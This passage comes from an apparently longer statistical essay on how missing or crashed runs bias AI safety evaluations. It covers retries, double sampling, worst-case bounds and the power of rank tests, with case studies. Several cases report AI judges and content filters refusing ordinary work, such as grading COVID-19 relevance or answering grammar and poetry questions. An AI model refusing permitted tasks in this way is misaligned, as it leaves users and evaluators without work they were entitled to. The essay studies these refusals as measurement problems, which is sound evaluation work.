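Rerunning the missing items may seem better than making assumptions about them, and evaluation software makes it easy. Mistral's *Retry failed records* describes a function that reruns only the failed records in an evaluation and puts the results into the original run. Inspect can retry a run several times before treating it as failed. Once the reruns fill every gap, the worst-case range shrinks to a single number.

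But that number can be just as biased as the one from dropping the missing runs. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of committing a violation on any attempt at any item. Half of the attempts that would be violations crash, and so do 5% of the others. Out of 100 attempts, 10 are completed violations and 76 are completed safe runs, so the violation rate among completed attempts is 10/86, or 11.6%.

Retrying doesn't change this rate. Each attempt has the same probabilities, so a completed run has an 11.6% chance of being a violation however many attempts it took. The evaluator ends up with 100 scores and reports a violation rate of about 12% instead of 20%.

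The bias is smaller if the item largely determines what the model does. In the extreme case, the model always commits a violation on 20% of the items and never on the rest, and crashes occur at random in the same proportions as before. Retrying then gives every item its correct score, so the reported rate is 20%. Most evaluations probably fall in between.

UK AISI warns that if a bug affects only certain kinds of input, retries give the model more chances on those inputs and can raise its success rate there. It advises evaluators to check that the results of retried runs don't differ significantly from those of other runs. That check can't detect the bias in the first example, because both groups have a violation rate of 11.6%.

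Inspect records the errors that led to each retry. An evaluator can use this record to count the runs that failed at the first attempt, treat their scores as missing and calculate the worst-case range. But some runs may never finish. UK AISI describes agent runs that hang every time and would make an evaluation restart forever, and it offers a setting that records them as errors instead.

### Rerunning a random sample under better conditions

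*Double sampling* means making a further effort to get data for a random sample of the missing cases. Survey researchers have used it since the 1940s, when Hansen and Hurwitz followed up a postal survey by interviewing some of the people who hadn't replied. A model evaluator would fix whatever stopped the runs, for instance by raising a time limit, and then rerun a random sample of the missing items. Because the sample is random, it represents all the missing items.

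Coppock and colleagues combine this method with worst-case bounds for cases that are still missing after the follow-up. Suppose a share q of the planned runs complete with an average score of μ, and a share r of the reruns complete with an average of ν. If λ is the unknown average for runs that fail again, the overall average is

qμ + (1 − q)[rν + (1 − r)λ].

On a scale from 0 to 1, the width of the range is (1 − q)(1 − r), where q is the share of runs that were not missing at first and r is the share of missing runs recovered by rerunning them. If 10% of runs are missing and a fifth of the reruns fail again, the width shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02.

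For example, model B completes 900 of 1,000 runs, with 100 violations. The evaluator reruns 50 of the 100 missing items. Forty of the reruns complete, with 12 violations, and ten fail again. The estimated violation rate among the missing items is between 12/50 and 22/50, or 24% to 44%. This puts B's overall rate between 12.4% and 14.4%, compared with 10% to 20% without the reruns. Because only 50 of the missing items were rerun, the new bounds have standard errors of 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

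Coppock and colleagues tested the method in a survey experiment on how news stories affect people's perception of political polarization. Of 1,980 participants, 536 didn't complete the later survey. The researchers chose 100 of them at random and offered $4 instead of the original $1, and 72 responded. The follow-up narrowed the worst-case range for the effect, measured on a scale from 0 to 6, from [−1.54, 1.71] to [−0.34, 0.57]. The new range still included zero, and each end had a larger standard error because it now relied partly on a small sample. Even so, the 95% confidence interval narrowed from 3.5 points to about 1.3.

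With only fifteen missing runs, an evaluator would normally rerun them all. Suppose four of A's five reruns finish and one has a violation, while eight of B's ten finish and two have violations. A then has 31 or 32 violations, and B has 12 to 14. In the worst case, the rates are 31% and 14%, and the p-value is 0.004. The evaluator could then declare A more harmful if the reruns are valid substitutes for the missing runs.

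Double sampling relies on what Coppock and colleagues call *outcome stability*, meaning that the follow-up gives the same outcome the first attempt would have given. They note that this can fail if the method of data collection affects the answers, if payment changes what people say, or if effects fade before the follow-up. Similarly, when an evaluation is rerun, a longer time limit gives an agent more opportunity to cause harm, a replacement judge may be stricter, and the provider may have updated the model since the first attempt.

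AI models pose a further problem because their outputs are random. Someone who ignored a survey usually still has much the same opinion when a researcher calls, but rerunning a model produces a new score rather than recovering the lost one. In the example of a model with a 20% violation rate, 14 of 100 first attempts crash, and 10 of those would have been violations. If the evaluator fixes the crashes and reruns all 14 items, only about 20% of the reruns will be violations, because every item has the same risk. The combined rate is about 12.8%, still far below 20%.

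The best solution is to recover the original run where possible. If a judge refused to grade an answer, the evaluator can give the saved answer to another judge. If an agent ran out of time, the evaluator may be able to resume the run from its saved state. If neither is possible, the evaluator can rerun a random sample of all the items under the improved conditions, including items that completed the first time, and estimate the violation rate from the new runs alone. In the example, this would give a rate of about 20%.

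## Whether runs go missing at random

An evaluator can safely drop missing runs if they are a random sample of the planned ones, or if both models lose the same kinds of runs at the same rates. Several recent AI evaluations report their failures in enough detail to test these conditions. Few of them measured harm, so most of this evidence bears on safety scores only indirectly.

### Crashes and resource limits

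The most detailed study of crashes is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026. It tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark that gives an agent tasks to complete at a command line and recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each. The study compared six resource limits, from exactly the recommended amounts to no limit. Under the tightest limit, the system killed a run as soon as it exceeded its allocation, and 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% when there was no limit.

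If these crashes were random, the runs that crashed would otherwise have succeeded about as often as the rest. Anthropic reports that most of them would have failed anyway, because the agent ran out of memory while trying something that wouldn't have worked. Tripling the limits cut the errors to 2.1% without a significant change in the success rate (p = 0.40). The success rates alone are weak evidence, because even if half of the recovered runs had succeeded, the overall rate would have risen by less than 2 percentage points, about as much as it varied between moderate settings. The main evidence for Anthropic's claim is therefore what its engineers saw in the crashed runs, and it doesn't say how many of those runs would have failed anyway.

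Anthropic also says that most of the crashes it first noticed had nothing to do with the model's ability to solve the tasks, but crashing could still be related to the outcome. A brief spike in memory use may be bad luck, but an agent that starts many heavy processes is more likely to have one. On one statistical task, some models start by installing many data-science packages and run out of memory before they write any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Two models can therefore crash at different rates on identical machines.

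Above three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points. Even if every recovered run succeeded, more than half of this gain must have come from runs that weren't crashing before. An evaluator who reran only the crashed items without a memory limit would therefore give those items an easier test than the others. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

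In a test of harmful agent tasks, an agent that was failing at its task would probably have done less harm, so dropping crashed runs would make the model look more harmful than it is. But this is a guess from coding results, and an agent that uses a lot of memory is not obviously more or less willing to do harm.

Whether a run times out is also related to its outcome. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), another study of Terminal-Bench, grades whatever an agent has produced when its time runs out, and only 11.8% of these timeouts pass. For the weakest agents, timeouts outnumber completed wrong answers, so dropping timeouts would raise those agents' scores most. The study leaves out other infrastructure failures, such as sandbox crashes and authentication errors, which account for about 27% of trials.

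Some technical failures look close to random. *MANGO Arena* (2026) has AI models run companies in a simulated supply chain. In its first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Luna's failures came from an account limit of 20 requests per minute, which doesn't depend on what the model writes, and they disappeared once the software stayed within it. The DeepSeek model still had seven failures in the second round. In each, it used its whole allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and wrote no answer. The prompts were ordinary, so the cause was something in how the model reasoned.

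The simulation originally recorded every failed call as a decision to order nothing and as a rule violation, so a busy connection could make a model look less compliant. The researchers changed the software to count failed calls separately.

*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on maintaining computer systems, sorts failures by when they happen. If the environment fails to start, the evaluators discard the attempt and retry it. Once the agent has begun, they score the attempt even if it ends abnormally, so an agent can't get a retry by breaking its own environment. A failure before the agent starts can't depend on what the agent did, although it may depend on the item.

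### Refusals by judges and content filters

Refusals are less likely than rate limits to be random because the judge or filter reacts to the text. In one of their simulations, Qu and colleagues assume that data lost to either cause are missing completely at random, reasoning that both causes are external. This assumption is reasonable for rate limits, but evidence from other studies makes it hard to defend for refusals.

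Bellibatlu and colleagues asked 25 judges which of two passages was more relevant to a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of these calls and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 22 judges from other companies refused none, although all 25 judges received the same prompts. Of Sonnet's 1,000 calls, 583 produced a verdict, 249 were refused and 168 returned unreadable answers.

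The study measured how often a judge gives the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. Refusals left the result unknown for 130 of Sonnet's 500 pairs of verdicts. Sonnet's rate of agreement with itself would be 0.486 if the verdicts in all 130 pairs differed and 0.746 if they all matched. Bellibatlu and colleagues report this range because they think a single estimate would depend on an assumption that nobody can check.

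They conclude that the missing verdicts are not missing at random, and warn that rewording an instruction can change whether a judge answers at all. Their data show clearly that refusal depends on the judge, but not that it depends on the verdict the judge would have given. When the researchers kept only the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude judges had answered under both wordings, their estimates of sensitivity to wording changed by at most 0.008, so the refused items made little difference on this measure. They could easily matter more in a harm evaluation, where a judge may refuse an item because of the danger it is supposed to score.

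A judge's refusals can also affect every tested model equally. In the evaluation of a Brazilian language model described in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a Claude judge refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the tested model answered. The other four questions still give a fair comparison between models, but they leave out the two questions most prone to refusal, and the original report didn't mention that these were missing.

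Content filters, in contrast, often affect only one of the models. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 2,131 reworded questions about language and literature. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to answer 47 of them, and the logs show that a content filter stopped the answer every time. The filter blocked every version of three questions, which suggests that it was reacting to their subject. Foster and colleagues scored the blocked answers as zero.

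Only 2.2% of Fable's answers were missing, but the questions were about grammar, logic and poetry. A safety evaluation deliberately includes questions about dangerous subjects, so the same filter would probably stop far more of its runs, especially those with the most dangerous requests.

Even a refusal can have a technical cause. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can recognise a child from a recording. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at first refused to estimate the speaker's age for 16.7% of one set of clips. The researchers later found that a software library had been garbling the audio, and after they updated it, Gemini refused none. An evaluator who had labelled those runs as safety refusals would have been wrong about why they were missing.

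The same study shows how much an error rate can depend on how missing answers are treated. All the speakers were under 13, so any answer that a speaker was over 13 was an error. On six-second clips, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview had an error rate of 42.5% among its usable answers, but about 65% of its answers were missing. A product that treats the user as a child whenever the model gives no answer would have an error rate of 14.7%, while one that treats the user as an adult would have a rate of 80.1%. These two rates are also the worst-case bounds on the model's error rate.

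### Empty and unreadable answers

One of the largest gaps in these studies comes from *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark in which an AI model acts as a manager and chooses between an option that achieves its goal but harms people and a safe option that performs worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit on its reasoning gave neither answer in 44.5% of cases, compared with 0.2% to 4.7% for the other seven configurations. Simhi and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning limit. When they searched for phrases such as "will not choose", they found none in this configuration's responses, so open refusals were probably rare.

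The study counted every missing answer as a failure, because a safe option was always available. Counted this way, the limited version of Gemini avoided harm in 34% of cases and the unlimited version in 56%. If the limited version left the same 44.5% unanswered in the scenarios that involved harm to people, it chose the safe option in about 62% of the cases it answered. Dropping the missing answers would then make it look safer than the unlimited version. With no assumption about what the missing answers would have been, the limited version's rate could then be anywhere from 34% to 79%.

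Simhi and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may help models handle such dilemmas, because the unlimited version scored better. But the missing answers alone could explain the difference in harm avoidance, and the researchers themselves advise caution about the limited version's results.

Foster and colleagues found a similar reversal between two versions of one Mistral model. Of the reasoning version's 2,131 answers, 757 (35.5%) were unreadable, while the ordinary version answered everything. With unreadable answers scored as zero, the reasoning version scored 19.3% and the ordinary version 27.9%. When the researchers dropped those answers and compared both versions on the 199 questions for which the reasoning version had at least one usable answer, the reasoning version scored 29.8% and the ordinary version 28.3%.

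Unreadable verdicts from judges can matter much less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 verdicts from seven judges, of which 5.8% were unreadable. The smallest judge produced most of these, and 23% of its verdicts were unreadable. Counting the unreadable verdicts as positive, as negative or not at all changed the error rate by less than 0.02 for five judges and by at most 0.061 for the other two. Each option treats all the unreadable verdicts the same way, so the worst-case change could be larger.

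### What a test of randomness can detect

An evaluator can test whether the share of missing runs varies with something known about every run, such as the model, topic or difficulty. *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages in a conversation affect an AI judge's yes/no answers. Of 84,088 responses, 7.1% were unreadable. The share was 9.7% in the baseline condition and 6.3% to 7.4% in the other three, a difference far too large to be chance, so the responses were not missing completely at random. Filling in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways changed the size of the main effect but not its direction.

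*MIRROR* (2026) is a benchmark of how accurately models assess their own limits. In one of its experiments, connection failures removed 28% of the results, and statistical tests again suggested that the results were not missing completely at random. The table shows how much one of the test conditions reduced the models' failure rate under four treatments of the missing results.

| Treatment of the missing results | Reduction in the failure rate |
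|---|---|
| Dropped | 72.9% |
| Adjusted for known features of the runs | 72.9% |
| Counted as wrong | 55.5% |
| Moderate dependence on the missing results themselves | 12.3% to 77.8% |

The adjustment gives more weight to completed results that resemble the missing ones. It didn't change the estimate here, even though the results weren't missing completely at random. The estimate changed only when the researchers made an assumption about the missing results themselves that no test on the available data can confirm.

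For the same reason, a test that finds no pattern is weak support for dropping runs. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) had language models fill in student questionnaires. It found no link between skipped answers and particular questions or student characteristics, and concluded that the answers were missing completely at random. The check couldn't show whether the models had skipped answers because of what those answers would have been, though the conclusion may well be right for a questionnaire about study habits.

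### Why differences between the models matter most

When only 0.3% of responses are missing, the comparison rarely changes. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 conversations in which a user with a serious illness asks for medication advice. Each model gave 1,500 responses. Four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses reached the length limit, and none of the other models' did. The judge scored the truncated responses anyway. Gemini gave unsafe advice at some point in 97.2% of conversations, the highest rate of the eight. Leaving out the four affected conversations changed this to 97.4% and did not change its rank. Even if all four had been safe, its rate would have been at least 96.4%, still well above the next model's 90.6%.

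*From Evidence to Action* (2026) shows that agent evaluations can also have few missing runs. It scored every planned run in its main benchmark and 2,062 of 2,073 runs in its additional experiments.

Larger gaps often fall mainly on one model or judge, as the table shows.

| Study | Reason for the gap | Most affected | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | No usable choice | 44.5% | 0.2% to 4.7% |
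| Foster and colleagues | Unreadable or blocked answers | 35.5% | 0% to 2.2% |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Judge refused | 24.7% | 0% to 5.1% |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Unreadable verdicts | 23% | about 3% on average |
| Jamil and Schmitt | Length limit | 0.3% | 0% |

A short calculation shows why an uneven gap is so harmful to a comparison. Suppose a model's violations keep their scores with probability v and its safe runs keep theirs with probability s. Among its completed runs, the odds of a violation are then

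true odds × v/s.

If v/s is the same for both models, it cancels when the evaluator divides A's odds by B's. For example, if the true violation rates are 30% for A and 10% for B, and a judge refuses half of each model's violations, A's odds of a violation are still 3.9 times B's among the completed runs. If the judge refuses half of A's violations and none of B's, the observed ratio is half its true value.

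Two models can each lose 10% of their runs and still have different values of v/s, for example if one loses them to a filter that stops violations and the other to network errors. The numbers of missing runs can also differ without causing bias. If one provider's servers fail at random but more often than the other's, v/s is still 1 for both models, and the evaluator loses only precision. The evaluator therefore needs to know why each run is missing, as well as how many are missing for each model.

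Whether a cause is related to harm depends largely on whether it responds to what the model does:

- Network outages, account-wide rate limits and failures before the agent starts usually don't respond to it. Dropping these runs is reasonable if the logs confirm the cause.
- Limits on memory, time and length respond to how the model works. A model that writes long answers or starts heavy processes will lose more runs, and the direction of the bias in a harm score is uncertain.
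- Content filters and judges respond to the text itself, often because it is dangerous. An evaluator should assume that these runs are informative unless there is evidence that they aren't.

A cause from the first group can still bias the comparison if the models ran under different conditions. Anthropic's engineers noticed, but didn't formally measure, that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly. If an evaluator runs A at a quiet hour and B at a busy one, B may lose more of its long runs to time limits. Running both models at the same times and in random order would prevent this.

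### What recovered runs could show

The most direct test would be to recover lost safety runs and compare their scores with those of runs that completed normally. No published study appears to have done this, although a few come close.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* excluded runs in which the simulated user had made a mistake. Restoring all of them changed no agent's completion or trust rate by more than 0.8 percentage points. This suggests that the exclusions did little harm, but these runs had scores from the start, and the mistakes were the simulated user's rather than the agent's. The researchers also reran attempts spoiled by the test setup and recorded each rerun beside the original.

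The truncated responses in Jamil and Schmitt's study have scores too. The change from 97.2% to 97.4% implies that three of the four affected conversations were unsafe. Four conversations are too few to show whether truncated runs differ from the rest.

Stewart and colleagues got answers for all the clips that Gemini had refused, but they can't compare them with the original answers for the other clips because the software had garbled those too.

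López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, recovered missing data on a much larger scale, though to train a model rather than evaluate one. They wanted a model to produce an example refusal for each of about 40,000 harmful political prompts. A single attempt failed for 19.9% of the prompts, which they suspect were the hardest. Repeated attempts with increasingly strong instructions to refuse left only 0.2% without an example. In an evaluation, such instructions would change the behaviour being measured.

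Judge refusals would be the easiest missing runs to check, because the tested model's answer still exists. An evaluator could send every answer the first judge refused to score, and a random sample of those it scored, to a second judge that will score both groups. If, for each model, the second judge finds violations equally often in the two groups, dropping the refused runs would be much easier to justify.

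## How much missing data the bounds can bear

Like Cochran, the economists Vazquez-Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest object that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful, though they call Manski's approach easy to apply and very flexible. They work with household surveys, where a large share of answers is missing. In a 1996 survey of older Americans, 12.4% of people with earnings didn't say how much they earned.

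An evaluator can check this objection exactly for the rank test. The numbers of planned and completed runs show whether a significant result is possible, and the size of the difference between the models shows how likely that result is.

### The limit on missing runs

On a continuous scale, the evaluator declares A more harmful only if W', the number of known pairs in which A's run scores higher, exceeds nm/2 + 1.96σ. W' can't be larger than n'm', the number of known pairs. If n'm' is itself below the threshold, A can't be declared more harmful even if every completed run of A scored above every completed run of B, and the same applies to B. Dividing by nm gives the limit that Zeng and colleagues prove. No result can be significant if

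n'm'/nm < 1/2 + z√((n + m + 1)/(12nm)),

where z is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. They also prove the converse, that above this limit some sets of completed scores do give a significant result.

With 100 planned runs per model, the right-hand side is 0.58. If each model loses 20 runs, the evaluator knows 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs, and a significant result is possible. If one model loses 20 and the other 30, the share is 56% and a significant result is impossible. The table shows how the limit changes with the number of runs.

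| Planned runs per model | Share of pairs that must be known | Most runs each model can lose | Most runs one model can lose if the other loses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 10 (20%) | 19 (38%) |
| 100 | 58% | 23 (23%) | 41 (41%) |
| 200 | 56% | 50 (25%) | 88 (44%) |
| 1,000 | 53% | 275 (27.5%) | 474 (47.4%) |
| Very large | 50% | 29.3% | 50% |

Many evaluations lose far fewer runs than this. In the first round of *MANGO Arena*, 7.6% of one model's calls and 2.8% of another's failed, which would leave 90% of the pairs known. But the version of Gemini that gave no usable choice in 44.5% of cases would exceed the limit in a continuous comparison with 100 runs per model, even if the other model completed every run.

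The limit doesn't depend on the scores, so an evaluator can calculate it as soon as the runs finish and decide whether to recover some of the missing runs before looking at any results.

### Power when the scores are normally distributed

Staying within the limit makes a significant result possible, but not necessarily likely. Zeng and colleagues estimated the test's power by simulation. They drew the two samples from normal distributions with the same spread but different means, then removed the same share of each sample at random. The table gives their results for 100 runs per model.

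| Missing from each model | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 3% | 90% | 100% |
| 15% | 0% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The drops are steep because missing runs reduce the number of known pairs. Let p be the chance that a random run of A scores higher than a random run of B. (Zeng and colleagues' power formulas use the reverse convention, the chance that A's run scores lower.) A shift of one standard deviation makes p about 0.76. If 10% of each model's runs are missing, there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 known pairs, and A scores higher in about 6,160 of them on average. W' has a standard deviation of about 286, so it passes the threshold of 5,802 about 89% of the time. If 15% are missing, there are 7,225 known pairs and W' averages about 5,490, so it passes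 the threshold only about 12% of the time.

With a shift of half a standard deviation, losing 5% of the runs cuts the test's power in half, and losing 10% nearly eliminates it, although an evaluator who dropped the missing runs would still have a power of about 90%. Zeng and colleagues describe the test's power as good, typically with 10% to 20% of the data missing, which is too optimistic for modest differences. In their later paper on the MMD test, they describe the rank test as having good power with around 10% missing, and the MMD test with 5% to 10%.

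When only scores above zero could go missing, the results for a shift of one standard deviation were similar. For a shift of three standard deviations, power was still good when more than 20% were missing, and with 1,000 runs per model it stayed good until almost 30% were missing.

### Why more runs may not help

With the worst-case test, more runs increase the power only if the share of missing runs is low enough.

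Suppose the evaluation grows while the shares of completed runs stay at n'/n and m'/m. The lower end of the range of W, as a share of all pairs, then settles at

(n'/n) × (m'/m) × p.

If this quantity is above 1/2, the lower end is above the value expected for equal models. Its distance from that value grows faster than the standard deviation as runs are added, so a large enough evaluation will almost certainly detect the difference. If the quantity is below 1/2, the lower end is below the value expected for equal models, and adding runs makes that more certain. Zeng and colleagues prove this for runs missing completely at random. If B is the more harmful model, 1 − p replaces p.

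For a shift of one standard deviation, p is 0.76, so the evaluator must observe both scores in at least 0.5/0.76 = 66% of the pairs. Each model can lose up to about 19% of its runs, or one model can lose 34% if the other loses none. For a shift of half a standard deviation, p is 0.64, and the limits fall to about 11% for each model or 22% for one model alone.

| Runs per model | Shift of 0.5, 10% missing | Shift of 0.5, 15% missing | Shift of 1, 15% missing | Shift of 1, 20% missing |
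|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Just below the threshold, adequate power can require an impractical number of extra runs. For a difference of half a standard deviation with 10% of runs missing, 5,000 runs per model give only 88% power, while 100 complete runs per model give 93%. Preventing ten crashes can therefore raise power more than adding thousands of runs.

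In the continuous version of the running example, the evaluator has both scores for 85.5% of the pairs. A must score higher in at least 68% of those pairs for the result to be significant whatever the missing scores are. With 1,000 planned runs per model instead of 100, and the same proportion missing, the requirement falls to about 61%, but adding more runs cannot bring it below 58.5%.

### The limits for pass/fail scores

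The limit above is for continuous scores. Pass/fail scores have a minimum and a maximum, which narrows the range of W, so the test can tolerate more missing runs. In the most extreme case, every completed run of A is a violation and every completed run of B is safe. With 100 planned runs per model, each model could lose 43 runs and the difference would still be significant in the exact worst case (p = 0.048).

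Real violation rates are much closer together, and the gap between them determines how many runs an evaluator can afford to lose. Let d be the difference between the two models' violation rates among completed runs, and suppose both models lose a share q of their runs. In the worst case, with A's missing runs all safe and B's all violations, the difference over all planned runs is

(1 − q)d − q,

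which is positive only if q is less than d/(1 + d). Above that share, no number of additional runs can produce a significant result. The table gives this threshold for three pairs of violation rates, along with the thresholds when only one model has missing runs.

| Violation rates among completed runs, A and B | Both models lose the same share | Only A loses runs | Only B loses runs |
|---|---|---|---|
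| 60% and 10% | 33% | 83% | 56% |
| 30% and 10% | 17% | 67% | 22% |
| 3% and 1% | 2% | 67% | 2% |

Missing runs of B, the model that looks safer, matter more than missing runs of A. Most of B's completed runs are safe, so counting its missing runs as violations can raise its violation rate a lot. Counting A's missing runs as safe has less effect because A's violation rate is already fairly low. An evaluator with limited time should therefore recover the safer-looking model's runs first.

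The last row is the most troubling for safety evaluations, where violations are often rare. Suppose models A and B each attempt 1,000 items and complete 970, with 29 violations for A and 10 for B. Dropping the missing runs gives a p-value of about 0.002. In the worst case, A has 29 violations in 1,000 runs and B has 40, so the bounds don't even show which model is more harmful. The objection that worst-case bounds are too wide is correct here, even though only 3% of the runs are missing.

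### The kidney-drug trial

The reanalysis of the kidney-drug trial shows how the test performs on real data when a moderate amount is missing. The drug, finerenone, is meant to reduce the protein albumin in the urine of people with diabetes and kidney disease. The trial randomly assigned 821 patients to a placebo or one of seven doses, and measured albumin relative to creatinine at the start and after 90 days. Between 4% and 11% of the patients in each group dropped out before the final measurement (4.3% in the placebo group).

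The original analysis filled each gap with the patient's last recorded value and found that the four highest doses worked. Zeng and colleagues instead compared the relative change in patients' measurements between each dose and the placebo. The table shows their one-sided p-values for those four doses. None of the three lower doses had a significant effect, whether or not they dropped the missing patients.

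| Dose | Patients missing | p-value if dropped | Worst-case p-value | Worst-case p-value, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 mg | 8.2% | 0.002 | 0.112 | 0.450 |
| 10 mg | 9.2% | 0.0004 | 0.072 | 0.358 |
| 15 mg | 8.8% | 0.000007 | 0.011 | 0.064 |
| 20 mg | 5.8% | below 0.0000001 | 0.00014 | 0.0009 |

The last column uses Holm's method to correct for testing seven doses. It multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next smallest by six, and so on. Without the missing patients, all four doses are still significant after this correction. Two-sided tests lead to the same conclusions.

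The 20 mg result shows that worst-case bounds can sometimes settle a comparison, though it is the only one that stays significant in the worst case after correction. It would hold even if every placebo patient who dropped out had improved more than all the patients on the drug, and every dropout on the drug had done worse than all the placebo patients. The 15 mg result loses significance under the same test, even though its p-value among the patients who stayed was 0.000007 and few doctors would expect dropouts to follow the extreme pattern needed to overturn it.

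The worst-case test also leaves out relevant evidence. Patients had up to four measurements between the first and the last, which give some information about those who left late. Among the patients who stayed, the evidence for an effect grew stronger with each of the four doses, as one would expect from a drug that works. Zeng and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of how much missing data can matter, not as medical advice.

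### Worst-case bounds in AI evaluations

Worst-case rank bounds appear to be absent from published AI evaluations, including safety evaluations. Even recent statistical work on the Mann-Whitney approach usually makes stronger assumptions about why data are missing. Dobler and colleagues (September 2026) mostly assume that values are missing completely at random, and study the weaker assumption of missing at random only in simulations.

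A few AI studies bound other quantities, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for a judge's agreement with itself. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models can stand in for people in surveys, has the largest set of such bounds. In one part of the study, nine models predicted the answers of 430 real people from six kinds of personal profile, such as demographic details with or without earlier survey answers. The researchers compared the average prediction error of every pair of profile types for each model, and did everything twice, which gave 270 comparisons.

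Some predictions were missing or invalid. Each prediction error had to lie between 0 and 1, so the researchers calculated the lowest and highest possible difference for each comparison by setting the missing errors to 0 or 1, first against one of the profiles and then in its favor. They then resampled the 430 people to account for sampling error.

| Method | Comparisons that exclude zero, out of 270 |
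|---|---|
| Bounds on missing answers alone | 256 |
| Sampling error alone, using only answers available for both profiles | 117 |
| Bounds and sampling error together | 102 |

The first figure is less impressive than it seems, because some models had very few missing answers. With no missing answers, the bounds shrink to a single number, which is almost never exactly zero. Three of the models made 72,240 predictions from summarized profiles, and only four of those predictions were unusable. Even the item with the lowest coverage had usable answers from both profiles in 86.6% of cases.

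The difference between 117 and 102 is more informative. Chidichimo and colleagues lost those 15 conclusions, about one in eight, by allowing for every possible missing answer. For example, giving a Mistral model more personal information seemed to make its predictions worse. The bounds alone supported this in both repetitions, with a range of 0.008 to 0.019 in the first. Including sampling error widened that range to −0.005 to 0.032, which includes zero, so the direction was no longer certain.

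These results suggest that worst-case bounds can still be useful when nearly all the data are present. They don't show how the rank test would perform in a safety evaluation, because the study compared average errors rather than ranks and didn't measure harm. The 270 comparisons also share people and models, so they aren't independent tests.

Labeling errors, like missing scores, can leave a wide range of possible results. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers language models that label items yes or no, for instance as harmful or harmless, when nobody can observe the true label. If the models' errors may be related in any way, the true share of harmful items could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however many labels the evaluator collects. Outside information about the labels' accuracy narrows this range, but assuming that harmful items tend to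 get more yes labels does not. The worst-case rank test treats every completed score as correct, so an evaluator who doubts the judge faces more uncertainty than the test's range of p-values shows.

### Wide ranges and missed dangers

A wide range reflects real ignorance, as Manski replied to Cochran. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less believable conclusions. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility. Starting with weak assumptions also shows which conclusions people can accept even if they disagree about the missing data. This matters when a developer and an outside evaluator explain the same crashes differently.

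The usual alternative is to report a margin of error that ignores the missing data. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) proposes a measure for election polls that covers both sampling error and nonresponse. It is the square root of the largest possible mean square error, where mean square error is the variance plus the squared bias. In the running example, B's violation rate among its completed runs is 11.1%, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. If all ten missing runs were violations, the true rate over the planned runs would be 8.9 points higher. The combined measure is √(3.3² + 8.9²), or 9.5 points, almost three times the standard error. With ten times as many runs and the same share missing, the standard error would fall to about 1 point, but the combined measure would still be about 9.

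This is a reason to report the range, but not to decide whether to act by the worst-case test alone, because a test that almost never declares a difference can miss a real danger. Suppose each model loses 10 of its 100 runs at random. If the models are equally harmful, an evaluator using the test will wrongly declare a difference about once in two million evaluations. If one model is more harmful by half a standard deviation, the evaluator will miss the difference 97% of the time.

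Manski himself criticizes basing decisions on significance tests, drawing on his work with Aleksey Tetenov on medical treatments. By convention, researchers limit false positives to 5% but accept a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real effect, and these figures have no basis in statistical theory. The tests also don't account for how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In a safety evaluation, wrongly suspecting a safe model may delay its release, while missing a dangerous one may lead to people being injured.

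Manski and Tetenov recommend *minimax regret* instead. Regret is how much worse the chosen option turns out to be than the best one available, and minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This rule can give a decision from the same bounds when the significance test can't.

In the example with rare violations, A's violation rate over its 1,000 planned runs is between 2.9% and 5.9%, and B's is between 1.0% and 4.0%. A's rate could be up to 4.9 percentage points higher than B's, if A's missing runs were all violations and B's were all safe. B's rate could be at most 1.1 points higher than A's. Someone who cares only about violations should therefore choose B, even though the bounds don't show that it is safer. This comparison ignores sampling error, and a real choice would also have to weigh how useful each model is.

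An evaluator who needs to show that A is more harmful, rather than choose between two models, still has to recover missing runs or defend an assumption about them. With 3% of runs missing and violation rates of 3% and 1%, a mild assumption could be enough. If B's missing runs were no more than four times as likely to be violations as its completed ones, B would have at most about 11 violations in 1,000 runs, compared with at least 29 for A.

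## Withheld results and unknown numbers of runs

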